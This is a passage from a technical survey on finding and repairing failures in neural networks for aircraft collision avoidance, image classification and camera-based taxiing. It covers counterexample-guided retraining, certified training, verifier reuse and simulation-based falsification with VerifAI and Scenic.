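The input set contains infinitely many points, so the weights must satisfy infinitely many constraints. The loop replaces these with a finite list of the counterexamples found so far, solves that easier problem, and adds to the list if the verifier finds another counterexample. If the loop stops, its answer also solves the full problem, at least locally, because the weights are the best choice under the listed constraints and the verifier has shown that they satisfy the rest.

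Whether it stops depends on the model, the input set and the verifier:

| Model | Input set | Counterexamples | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst violation each time | Yes |
| Single ReLU unit | A range for each input | Worst violation each time | Yes |
| Whole network | Bounded | Worst violation each time | Unknown |
| Whole network | Unbounded | Worst violation each time | No |
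| Any | Any | Any violation | No |

A linear function on a square takes its lowest and highest values at the corners, so the worst violation is always at a corner. Once the loop has repaired the function at a corner, that corner cannot be a counterexample again, so four rounds are enough. This argument does not apply to a network with hidden layers, because the worst point can lie anywhere in the input set and can move whenever the weights change. For unbounded input sets, Boetius and colleagues constructed a small network in which the counterexamples and the weights both diverge to infinity.

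The last row matters because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Suppose the function f(x) = θ − x must satisfy f(x) ≥ 0 for all x between 0 and 1, which requires θ ≥ 1, and each repair sets θ to the smallest value that fixes the counterexamples found so far. Starting from θ = 0, a verifier might return x = 1/6, so θ becomes 1/6. It might then return 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each is a genuine counterexample, but θ stays below 1/2, so the repair never succeeds. A verifier that returned the worst violation would have returned x = 1 first, and a single repair would have been enough.

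Boetius and colleagues modified a verifier so that it could either stop early or search for the worst violation. They used each version to repair four kinds of network, including 34 cases from ACAS Xu and 50 from an image classifier for handwritten digits. Searching for the worst violation often reduced the number of repair rounds, but on the ACAS Xu and digit networks each search took so much longer that stopping early was faster in most cases. A falsifier was faster still. On the digit network, a gradient attack found counterexamples about ten times as quickly as the early-stopping verifier, and some of its counterexamples were more severe. It makes sense to repair with the falsifier until it finds no more counterexamples, then switch to the verifier. The verifier often needed several more rounds because it found failures that the attack had missed. Some repairs failed with both versions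 of the verifier.

It is hard to tell how often the loop gives up on a network that can be repaired, but this can be measured for linear models. Boetius and colleagues also took 100 linear models from a database index, where each must keep its error below a limit, and solved the full repair problem directly by checking only the ends of each input range. After this, 72% of the models satisfied the stricter limit. The other 28% presumably can't be repaired, since the direct method finds a repair whenever one exists. Two existing tools based on the loop reached only 58% and 30%, so they missed repairs that existed even for these simple models.

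### Forty collision avoidance networks

Muraro's thesis gives the most detailed account of the loop on aircraft networks. It uses HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS X, because most of the real systems are not public. Like ACAS Xu, HorizontalCAS divides the work among separate networks, and it has 40 of them. Both aircraft's speeds are fixed, so each network takes three inputs rather than the five that ACAS Xu uses. Each network has five hidden layers with 248 units in total.

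Muraro first trained each network for 1,000 passes over 53,792 examples, which took about 15 minutes. The loop then needed only one further pass per round, and a full round of training, verification and correction took a few seconds. Muraro ran it for one property at a time:

| Requirement | Rounds, on average | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 11.1 | 0.0087 |
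| Intruder near, approaching from the right: "strong left" | 13.0 | 0.0043 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | Already satisfied | None |
| Intruder far away on the left: "clear of conflict" | 3.3 | 0.0103 |
| Intruder far away on the right: "clear of conflict" | 2.3 | 0.0070 |
| Intruder far away, even if ahead: "clear of conflict" | 6.7 | 0.0118 |
| Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 44.4 | 0.0202 |

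The loop ended with a proof on every network to which these properties apply, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. The accuracy losses are tiny. A loss of 0.0087 percentage points on 53,792 examples would be about five examples.

They are less impressive because the regions are so small. The first property covers distances from 250 to 400 feet, a range of 0.2 radians in the intruder's bearing and 0.005 radians in its heading. That is roughly one part in 15 million of the full input range. A network can change its advice completely in such a region with almost no effect on its average accuracy. The accuracy figure does indicate that retraining did little damage elsewhere, at least on average.

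Muraro notes that the property in the last row of the table disagrees with part of the original table, so the new training examples contradicted some of the old ones. The loop still enforced the property, but it took four times as many rounds as for the first property and caused the largest loss of accuracy. The loop would also have enforced the property if the property had been wrong and the original table right.

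### Why images are harder

Networks that classify images are much less robust before retraining. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on greyscale pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs, with ten classes in each set. Ordinary training gave good accuracy, 88.2% on the clothing and 92.4% on the signs. They then used the verifier Marabou to check robustness around 200 test images from each set, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 0.1. Marabou could prove robustness for 0 to 1.5% of the images, depending on the definition of robustness.

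They compared three definitions: the label must stay the same, no score may move by more than 10, or the scores may move by at most ten times the change in the input. The third, a *Lipschitz* condition, limits how steep the function can be. It is far stricter than the second, because an input change of 0.1 may move the scores by at most 1.

Casadio and colleagues retrained the networks with penalties for violating these conditions. A gradient attack chose the inputs at which training applied the penalty, so this tests the penalty version of step 3 without a verifier in the loop. The table gives the percentage of images for which Marabou proved each property afterwards:

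| Images and property | Ordinary training | Penalty on score changes | Penalty on steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, scores move by at most 10 | 0.5 | 65.8 | 100 |
| Clothing, same label | 1.5 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Signs, scores move by at most 10 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Signs, same label | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training for a stricter property than the one to be proved clearly helps. Marabou could not prove the steepness limit itself for any image. The figures of 100% and 97% are easy to overrate, because a network can keep all its scores within 10 of their old values and still assign a different label if the two highest scores were close together. Proofs that the label stays the same, which is what a driver would care about, cover a third of the clothing images and fewer than one in twenty of the signs.

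The penalties did little harm to accuracy. With the penalty on steepness, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.6% on the clothing images and rose slightly on the sign images. These figures come from networks with 100 hidden units. The networks used for the proofs had only 30 so that Marabou could handle them.

Adding altered images to the training data did worse than the penalties. Casadio and colleagues added two altered copies of each image, with its original label. Accuracy on ordinary test images went up, but attacks succeeded more often on the retrained networks than on the originals. With a much larger network of 18 layers, the added images did improve robustness, though less than the penalties did. A developer who adds counterexamples to the data and checks only the test accuracy could therefore make a small network less robust without noticing.

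### Training with the proof in mind

Instead of training first and repairing later, a developer can aim for robustness from the start. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the examples themselves. Robust training minimises the worst loss in a neighbourhood of each example:

minimise over θ the sum, over all examples x, of the largest loss at any x′ close to x.

Nobody can compute that largest loss quickly for a big network, so *adversarial training* estimates it by running a gradient attack and trains on whatever the attack finds. Attacks can miss the worst point, so the estimate may be too low. In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, this method reduced accuracy the most, by 3.1 percentage points on the clothing images and 8.9 on the sign images.

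*Certified training* overestimates the loss instead of underestimating it. It computes an upper bound on the loss, with the same kind of calculation that verifiers use, and minimises that bound. A small enough bound also proves that the network is robust. "Certified" refers to this proof, not to approval by an authority. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) explain in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* that a network can resist every known attack and still be hard to verify, because the verifier's approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove anything. Certified training reduces this problem by pushing the weights towards values for which bounds that are quick to compute are also tight.

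Training with looser bounds sacrifices more useful behaviour to prove the same requirement, as the toy network shows. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by w₁ + w₂. To bring that bound down to 0.98 with equal weights, training must lower both to 0.49, which halves every output. The linear relaxation from the previous section gives a bound of 1.5w when both weights equal w, so w can be about 0.65. The exact analysis allows w to be 0.98. The network satisfies the requirement in all three cases.

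Researchers have tried to reduce this loss in two ways. SABR computes bounds for smaller boxes inside each neighbourhood. This makes the bounds tighter and the networks more accurate, but the bounds no longer cover the whole neighbourhood, so a slower verifier has to complete the proof after training. Koller and colleagues use zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that capture some of the relationships between units' values. Their training shrinks the zonotope by pushing all the possible outputs towards its centre. They report results competitive with other robust training methods, and their networks can be verified with fast methods that don't split the problem into cases.

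Certified training suits local robustness, where the developer knows in advance that the property should hold around every training image. It helps less with an unexpected failure found after training in a small part of the input range. A bound computed during training does not apply to images outside the training set, so the developer has to run a verifier on each of those.

### Solving for the weights, or patching around them

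Training on the corrected examples adjusts the weights but doesn't guarantee that the network will get even those examples right. Another approach is to calculate the new weights exactly.

In the toy network this is simple. The four on-off cases divide the square into four triangles. The output is linear on each triangle, so its largest value there is at a corner. The triangles have five distinct corners, and both hidden units are zero at three of them. The other two corners are (1, 0), which requires w₁ ≤ 0.98, and (1, 1), which requires w₂ ≤ 0.98. These two inequalities replace the infinitely many constraints of the original problem. The solution closest to the old weights sets both to 0.98, and it is proven correct without any loop.

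However, one has to list all the regions. A 2021 method by Sotoudeh and Thakur takes this approach and is guaranteed to finish and to make the smallest possible change. But according to Boetius and colleagues, it can handle only two-dimensional sets of inputs. ACAS Xu has five inputs, and an image has thousands.

A third option leaves the weights alone and corrects the result. Adding one more unit to the toy network gives

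y′ = y − ReLU(y − 0.98),

which equals y wherever y is at most 0.98 and equals 0.98 everywhere else. The 99% of the square that was right stays exactly as it was. Capping a number is easy, of course. If the requirement concerns the choice between advisories, the patch also has to know for which inputs to step in.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a patch for ACAS Xu. A developer divides the input range into boxes along the grid of the original advisory table. For each box, a verifier checks whether the network can give any advisory that disagrees with the table. Where it can, the system stores a correction from the table and uses that instead of the network's output. In an earlier version, which covered only horizontal manoeuvres, the corrections took up less memory than the network. The combined system agrees with the table everywhere by construction, so this agreement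 does not depend on how well retraining works. But the method requires a complete table of correct answers, which few applications have.

Controllers that act repeatedly pose a further problem, because the mistake may lie several steps before the failure. If a car is about to hit an obstacle, it may already be too fast for braking to help. Correcting the output at the last moment is useless, and the repair has to change what the controller did earlier. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a method for this called ReachECO. Their controllers divide the possible situations into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. The repair works as follows:

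1. Starting from all permitted initial states, compute every state that the system could reach at the next step, and continue until some of them lead to an unsafe state.
2. For the states just before the failure, try other actions. If one avoids the danger, note it as a constraint on that cell.
3. If none does, go back one step in time and look for an action that allows a safe continuation for one step longer. Repeat if necessary.
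4. Combine the constraints. Two failures may call for different actions in the same cell, and the method then has to find another way round one of them.
5. Change the affected cells and continue the computation from the earliest step that the change affects.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it declares safe is safe. It may also return "unknown", for instance if it works back to the initial states without finding a repair. They implement it for a type of controller that developers can train like a neural network and then convert exactly into a logic circuit, so each repair is a small change to the circuit and leaves all other cells untouched. The procedure repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks, including a docking manoeuvre.

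This is a stronger guarantee than any form of retraining offers. Kresse and colleagues point out that retraining changes a controller everywhere and may add new failures, and that fine-tuning methods are not guaranteed to terminate. Their guarantee depends on the finite cells, so a developer who wants it has to choose this type of controller before training and cannot add the guarantee to an ordinary network afterwards.

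### Discarding networks instead of fixing them

The initial weights and the order of the training examples are random, so training the same design twice on the same data gives two somewhat different networks. If training takes little compute, a developer can train a dozen networks and discard the bad ones, but the bad ones are hard to recognise when all have done well on the available data.

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) relies on the idea that there are many ways to be wrong but few ways to be right, so networks that are right should agree with each other, even on unfamiliar inputs. For each pair of networks, a verifier uses bisection to search for the largest difference between their outputs over a chosen input range. For example, if it finds an input where the outputs differ by at least 8, it tries 12, and if it proves that no such input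 exists, it tries 4. The method averages these maximum differences for each network, removes the quarter of the networks with the highest averages, and repeats.

In one test, Amir and colleagues trained 16 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, on a track from −2.4 to 2.4, and then used the verifier to compare them on a track from −10 to 10. The method kept three networks. In 20,000 simulated runs on a longer track, five of the original 16 did well, including those three, so the method had removed all 11 poor networks and two good ones. A second test used 16 networks for Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Nine of them performed badly under conditions that were not in their training. The method removed all nine and ended with the network that did best in the simulations.

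Amir and colleagues also replaced the verifier with gradient searches and got worse results. The searches often missed the largest disagreement, so bad networks looked better than they were and were often kept. Completeness made a practical difference here, whereas for repair an incomplete search worked well as a first step.

Agreement between networks suggests quality but doesn't guarantee it, because networks trained on the same data could all learn the same mistake and agree on it. The method proves no safety property of the network it selects, so a developer would still have to verify that network and perhaps repair it.

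### The cost of verifying again

A proof applies to only one set of weights, so after even one pass of retraining, the developer has to check all the properties again, not only the one that failed. Muraro's networks were small enough for a full round to take a few seconds. Ladner and colleagues chose the competition's time limit so that all 186 ACAS Xu queries fit into six hours. At that limit, 44 rounds would take 11 days. Today's best tools are much faster than that on most of the queries, but larger networks would make each round slow again.

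A verifier can reuse some of its work from one query to the next if the network stays the same. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the combinations of unit states that a search has ruled out. For example, suppose a verifier has shown that no input can violate the property while unit 3 is on and unit 8 is off. It can skip that combination in the next query if that query narrows the set of inputs or looks for a more severe violation. If the next query widens the set of inputs, the old result doesn't apply.

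They added this to Marabou and measured the effect on three kinds of task that involve many related queries:

- To find how large a change a digit classifier tolerates, a tool tries one distance after another. Saving the dead ends cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185, out of 1,000.
- A spacecraft docking system came with a second network, whose purpose was to certify that the craft reaches its goal safely. The retraining loop for that second network produced 680 queries. Marabou answered 189 of them directly and had to divide the input range for the other 491. For these, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.
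- To explain a decision of a traffic sign classifier, a tool looks for a small set of pixels that settles the label whatever the other pixels show. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced dead ends that later queries could reuse. On these, the final sets were hardly smaller (844 pixels on average instead of 849), but after the first 20 seconds or so they tended to shrink faster.

The docking queries come from a real retraining loop, but the savings arose within each round, when the verifier split a query into smaller ones. It cannot reuse saved dead ends after the weights change.

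Proofs about many similar alterations of one image can also share work. A verifier that computes bounds layer by layer might prove that, whenever the values after the third layer lie within certain ranges, the label stays the same. Researchers call such a set of ranges a *template*. If a later query leads to values inside the template, the verifier can stop at layer three. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup:

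speedup = 1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L)

L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, ρ is the share of queries that fit the template, and c is the extra time for making and checking templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time. For a network with seven layers, a template after the third layer and c = 0.1, verification is about 1.3 times as fast if 60% of the queries fit, but 4% slower if only 10% fit.

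Das and colleagues found that the share varies widely with the network and the training method. A template has to be wide enough to contain many queries, but a wide template leaves more units undecided between on and off, and then the proof for the remaining layers fails. Their tool tries a small sample of queries first and skips templates if they don't look worthwhile. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the previous method with templates.

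A retraining loop most needs to reuse verification work from one version of the network to the next, but the options for this are weaker. Elsaleh and colleagues mention several tools, including IVAN, which records which units were worth splitting in the old network and tries the same splits in the new one. This can save time if the two networks are similar, but the old splits only guide the search, and the verifier must still recompute every bound with the new weights.

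More of the earlier proof remains valid if the repair doesn't change the early layers. In the toy network, the bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 depends only on the hidden units, so it still holds when a repair changes the last layer's weights, w₁ and w₂. After each such repair, we can check the property by comparing the larger weight with 0.98. Ordinary retraining also changes the hidden layers, so the bound has to be proved again.

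## How are failures found when the network reads camera images inside a larger system?

The ACAS Xu properties describe dangerous situations directly, because each of the five inputs is a physical quantity such as a distance or a speed. A camera image supplies thousands of inputs, and no pixel means anything by itself, so nobody can write down ranges of pixel values that cover every image of a runway in fog. Most verification research on images therefore covers only local robustness to small changes in each pixel. But the dangers to a camera-based function in service are fog, glare, worn markings and vehicles in odd positions, which change an image in quite different ways from these small pixel changes.

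### Why pixel distance misses the hazard

A row of six pixels showing a white stripe on a black background has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. If the camera turns slightly, the stripe moves one pixel to the right and the values become 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Two pixels have changed by 1, the full range from black to white. A local robustness property that includes the second image must let every pixel change by up to 1. It then includes every possible image, even one without a stripe, so no useful network could satisfy it. With a limit of 0.1, the property covers faint noise but excludes the shifted stripe.

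Real cameras produce much larger shifts. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) derives how pixels move when a camera moves. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the middle of the image shifts by f·tan ψ, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a one-degree turn shifts it by about 17 pixels. A slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel in the image (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*).

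The required output is just as hard to state. Suppose a network estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. A large error in one image may do no harm, because the next image arrives before the aircraft has moved far, but a smaller error in the same direction in every image can keep the aircraft off the centreline for the whole runway. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) consider it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to formally specify a perception component by itself. They instead state the requirement for the whole vehicle, because it is easy to define whether an aircraft has stayed near a line.

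### A requirement for the whole system, with a margin

In TaxiNet, an experimental aircraft taxiing system from Boeing, a camera on the right wing faces forward, and a neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line. A hand-coded controller turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle, called a *closed loop*, repeats. A flight simulator can run the whole loop, including generating the images.

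Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, wrote this in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary mathematical conditions. If d(t) is the distance from the centreline at time t, the requirement is

always |d(t)| ≤ 1.5.

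They also tested starts up to 8 metres off the line, which would break this rule at once. For those runs they used a weaker rule that requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ends.

A simple pass or fail gives a search little to go on, so the tools compute a numerical margin. For the "always" version, it is the smallest value of 1.5 − |d(t)| over the run. For the weaker version it is

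the largest value, over all t up to 10 seconds, of the smallest value of 1.5 − |d(t′)| from t to the end.

Suppose the aircraft starts 6 metres off, is back near the line by the tenth second and never strays more than 1.2 metres after that. The margin is 0.3 metres. If it strays to 1.9 metres in the twentieth second, the margin is −0.4 and the run violates the requirement. A falsifier looks for the scene with the lowest margin, and a pass by 0.1 metres indicates a more promising place to look than a pass by 1.2. (The literature calls this margin the "robustness" of a formula, which has nothing to do with local robustness.)

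### How VerifAI and Scenic search for failing scenes

VerifAI is an open-source toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that automates this search. It treats the simulator as a black box, so it needs no access to the network's weights and no gradients. The work proceeds as follows:

1. The engineer connects a simulator and supplies the system as runnable code, including the network, the controller and a model of how the vehicle moves.
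2. The engineer describes the possible scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which a value can be a fixed number or a probability distribution, subject to constraints.
3. A sampler picks one concrete scene.
4. The simulator renders the scene and runs the closed loop.
5. A monitor computes the margin of the requirement.
6. VerifAI records the scene's parameters and the margin in a table, and the search returns to step 3.

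The Scenic program for TaxiNet has six parameters. It picks a time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. With a probability of two thirds, it sets no rain and picks one of six cloud types with equal probability. Otherwise, it sets the rain to between 25% and 100% and allows only clouds that can produce rain. It places the aircraft up to 2,000 metres along the runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, and at an angle of up to 30 degrees. The program generates only scenes that could occur, while choosing pixel values at random would mostly produce noise.

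Uniform random sampling and Halton sampling, which spreads the scenes more evenly over the ranges, both ignore earlier results. Active samplers use the margins from earlier scenes to choose new ones. *Cross-entropy* sampling, for instance, starts from a given distribution and shifts it each round towards the scenes that came closest to failure. Fremont and colleagues extended Scenic so that an active sampler can choose some parameters while the program draws the rest at random.

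In one test, Dreossi and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes at 15 metres. The falsifier could vary the positions of all the objects, the speed and reaction time of the self-driving car, and the colour of the broken-down one. It found that the network missed the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange. The lane change then began too late and the cars crashed. An engineer can understand this failure and look for it on a real road, unlike the pattern of noise that a pixel-level attack would have produced.

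The table of failing scenes, which the developers call an *error table*, helps to find such explanations. Each row is a counterexample and each column is a parameter, such as brightness, position or car model. For ordered parameters, VerifAI uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the failing scenes vary most. For the others, it finds the most common combinations of values.

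### Counterexamples as training data for a car detector

With rendered images, the correct answer for each failing input is easy to supply, because the program that renders the image also places the cars in it. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) used this to improve squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars.

Their image generator has 14 parameters, which set the background (one of 35), one to three cars from 36 models, the cars' positions, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The team trained squeezeDet on 1,500 random images and tested it on 750 others. In the test, 98.5% of its boxes matched a real car (*precision*), and it found 98.4% of the real cars (*recall*). An image counted as a counterexample if its precision or recall was below 75%, so one missed car was enough, since no image had more than three.

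Despite the good test results, failures were easy to find. Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, added half of each set to the training data and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they also tried ordinary augmentation, which crops, mirrors and blurs existing training images. The table shows the results on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four methods:

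| Change to the training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 76.3 |
| Ordinary augmentation of half the images | 69.9 | 81.4 |
| 750 counterexamples, uniform random | 77.0 | 88.2 |
| 750 counterexamples, Halton | 79.8 | 88.3 |
| 750 counterexamples, cross-entropy | 78.4 | 78.7 |
| 750 counterexamples, random but kept different from each other | 76.7 | 88.2 |

Training on counterexamples clearly worked better here than ordinary augmentation, and a varied set worked better overall than the concentrated set from cross-entropy sampling. But the varied counterexamples were slow to find, taking 92 seconds each with Halton sampling and 30 seconds each with uniform sampling.

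The comparison favours counterexamples, however, because the original network failed on every test image and the added images came from the same samplers as the test images. The experiment also lacks an important control, a network trained on 750 extra random images chosen regardless of whether the original network failed on them. Part of the gain could therefore come from having 50% more training images.

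The team then repeated the loop with uniform sampling. Generating the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. Precision on the ordinary test images rose slightly, so retraining had not harmed the network's general performance. Dreossi and colleagues treat the growing search time as an informal measure of increasing assurance. That is fair for the frequency of failures, but the failures did not become milder. The original network had a precision of 70% on the first set of counterexamples, the best network from round one had 59% on the second set, and the best from round two had 53% on the third.

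The error table made the search more efficient. The cars that appeared most often in the failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most common backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. When the team sampled only from the regions identified in the table, 10,000 attempts produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for uniform sampling and 287 for Halton sampling. Retraining with only 250 of these images gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1% on the mixed test set, about as good as retraining with 750 random counterexamples.

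The explanations drawn from the table are less reliable. In one set of 500 counterexamples, the combination of a forest road, a white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. The team concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But a combination can be common among the failures because it is common among all the images, and a table of failures alone cannot rule this out. The team also interprets the principal components inconsistently, first stating that a large value marks a parameter that hardly matters for the failure, then treating a large value as a sign that the network is sensitive to that parameter.

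### Finding out why an aircraft left the runway

The TaxiNet study avoids this problem because its table includes the successful runs. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not guess its weak points from gaps in the training data. They ran more than 4,000 random 30-second scenes in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft met the weaker requirement in only 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%.

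Fremont and colleagues plotted the margin against each parameter and found three patterns. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light is dim. The aircraft veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where a second runway crosses and interrupts the markings. On cloudless afternoons, TaxiNet's performance varied for no obvious reason, although the image was bright and clear.

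Comparing images from different times suggested that the afternoon failures were caused by the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. To test this, the researchers simulated cloudless scenes at evenly spaced times, once with shadows and once without. The fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs.

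To find out which part of the system was at fault, they also reran the failing scenes with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft now met the requirement every time, so the network rather than the controller was responsible for all the failures.

For the retraining, they kept the size of the training set and the training settings as before and changed only the images:

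| Training images | Runs that met the requirement (%) | Runs that left the runway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55 | 9.1 |
| New random set from the Scenic program | 82 | 3.9 |
| New set with Halton sampling | 83 | 0.6 |
| New set with more images from the crossing and the runway's start | 86 | 0.5 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the original images with a broad, random set chosen without using the counterexamples. This removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the crossing remained a problem. For the last row, the researchers raised the share of images taken between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway from 20% to 50%, and the share taken in the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than before on the rest of the runway.

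Fremont and colleagues also ran the experiment that was missing in 2018, training the network from the second row further with 20% more images. With extra random images, 85% of runs met the requirement. With images from the failure-prone scenes that cross-entropy sampling had found, the figure was 82%, no better than before. With images of the crossing alone, it fell to 73%. The sampler had worked as intended, since 95% of its scenes started between 1,200 and 1,600 metres. Evidently, adding training images that focus on one kind of failure can make the network worse in other situations.

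The two studies use different networks, tasks and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that failing scenes are more reliable as a guide to what is wrong than as extra training data. The researchers regard the remaining 14% of failures as clearly too many for a safety-critical system. Their new training images and test runs all came from one simulator, so the improvement may be smaller on a real runway.

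### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

Another team from Berkeley, with the motoring organisation AAA and the electronics company LG, re-ran simulated failures on a test track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops and then walks on. The team varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they wait. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

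VerifAI simulated 1,294 scenes, and 2% of them violated the requirement. The researchers picked seven scenes and repeated them in a real car with a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform:

| Result in simulation | Scenes | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failing scenes | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. The simulation was therefore a good guide to which tests were worth the effort. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day for about 25 runs.

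The simulation predicted individual track runs poorly. In one scene the simulated car kept 5.85 metres away, but on the track it once came within 1.94 metres. In another scene, the minimum distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres over five runs. Part of the variation came from the test equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

A proof about the simulation could also hold for the real car if the two never differed by more than a known amount and the simulated margin was larger than that amount. The researchers measured the difference by re-simulating four of the track runs with the parameters recorded on the track. At the worst point, the car's real and simulated paths were about 5 to 11 metres or seconds apart. The largest simulated margin among the seven scenes was 3.45 metres, so they concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough for guarantees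 about the real car.

The experiment does not settle whether simulated camera images are valid, because the car detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The researchers also attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to a failure to detect the pedestrian, four to poor planning and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would go. For a camera, even small details of how the simulator draws light and shadow could matter. A developer can at least check individual failures. For example, a developer testing TaxiNet could taxi the aircraft on a clear afternoon and compare the network's estimates with the measured position.

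Validation against reality does not uncover failures that the search missed. A falsifier proves nothing when it finds no counterexample, and it can only vary the parameters that someone has included. A search over time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position cannot reveal that a network makes errors in snow or when another aircraft is ahead.

### Proofs over scene parameters

A proof could cover every scene within the chosen parameter ranges, but the verifier needs a mathematical description of how the parameters determine the pixels. A full flight simulator is far too complicated for this, so researchers have restricted the scenes.

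Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, consider flat surfaces such as runways, road markings and traffic signs. For these, the camera's movement alone determines how an image changes. Their method has four steps:

1. For each pixel, calculate which point of the original image appears there after the camera has moved, and take the brightness of that point. This makes the pixel's value a function of the movement.
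2. Sample the function at some movements and fit straight lines above and below it.
3. The function might cross a line between two samples. Calculate how steep it can be, which limits how far it can rise or fall between them, and shift the lines until a crossing is impossible.
4. Pass the lines to a verifier, which tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same for all movements in the range.

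Durand and colleagues applied the method to a network that decides whether the runway is visible, to advise a pilot on whether to continue an approach. The verifier could prove that the network's answer stayed constant for only 16% of the test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it turned by up to one degree. The answer may still be constant for the other images, because the verifier lets each pixel vary between its own two lines and so also considers images that no camera could take. Even so, a developer could not offer such a result as evidence of safety. The network had not been trained for robustness, and Durand and colleagues suggest doing that next.

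Proofs are harder to obtain for larger movements. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, the share of proven images fell from 76% for a sideways turn of up to one degree to 25% for five degrees and zero for ten. Dividing the range into smaller pieces may recover some of these proofs. The method assumes that nothing blocks the view and that the lens distortion is known, and its proofs do not cover fog or glare.

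Other work covers networks that estimate a position. A landing system might locate fixed points in the image, such as the corners of a runway, and calculate the aircraft's position from them. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) uses the permitted error in the position to set a separate error limit for each point. This is stricter than necessary, because a larger error at one point may be harmless if the others are accurate. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, limit the errors jointly and proved many cases under strict limits for which separate checks failed. They tested their method on images of a parked aircraft. Their input set consists of all mixtures of an original image and several altered versions. Such mixtures represent gradual changes in lighting better than movement, because mixing two images of a shifted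 object produces two faint objects rather than one in between.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, design the network and its guarantee together. They use the known shape of a sign or runway marking and the camera's parameters to build a model that generates the exact image for any camera position. With this model, they train a network that estimates the position with a proven limit on the error. The guarantee holds only while the whole marking is in view, the image is pure black and white, and the number of wrong pixels, including any caused by wear to the marking, stays within a set limit.

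The closed loop was tested to learn about the vehicle's path, but none of these proofs concerns that path. Estornell and colleagues prove statements about paths. They start with a range of possible states, compute bounds on every pixel, and use those bounds to find the possible control commands. From these commands they compute the range of states at the next moment, then repeat the process. The method allows each object in the picture to move separately. So far they have applied it to simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the picture consists of a few moving parts.

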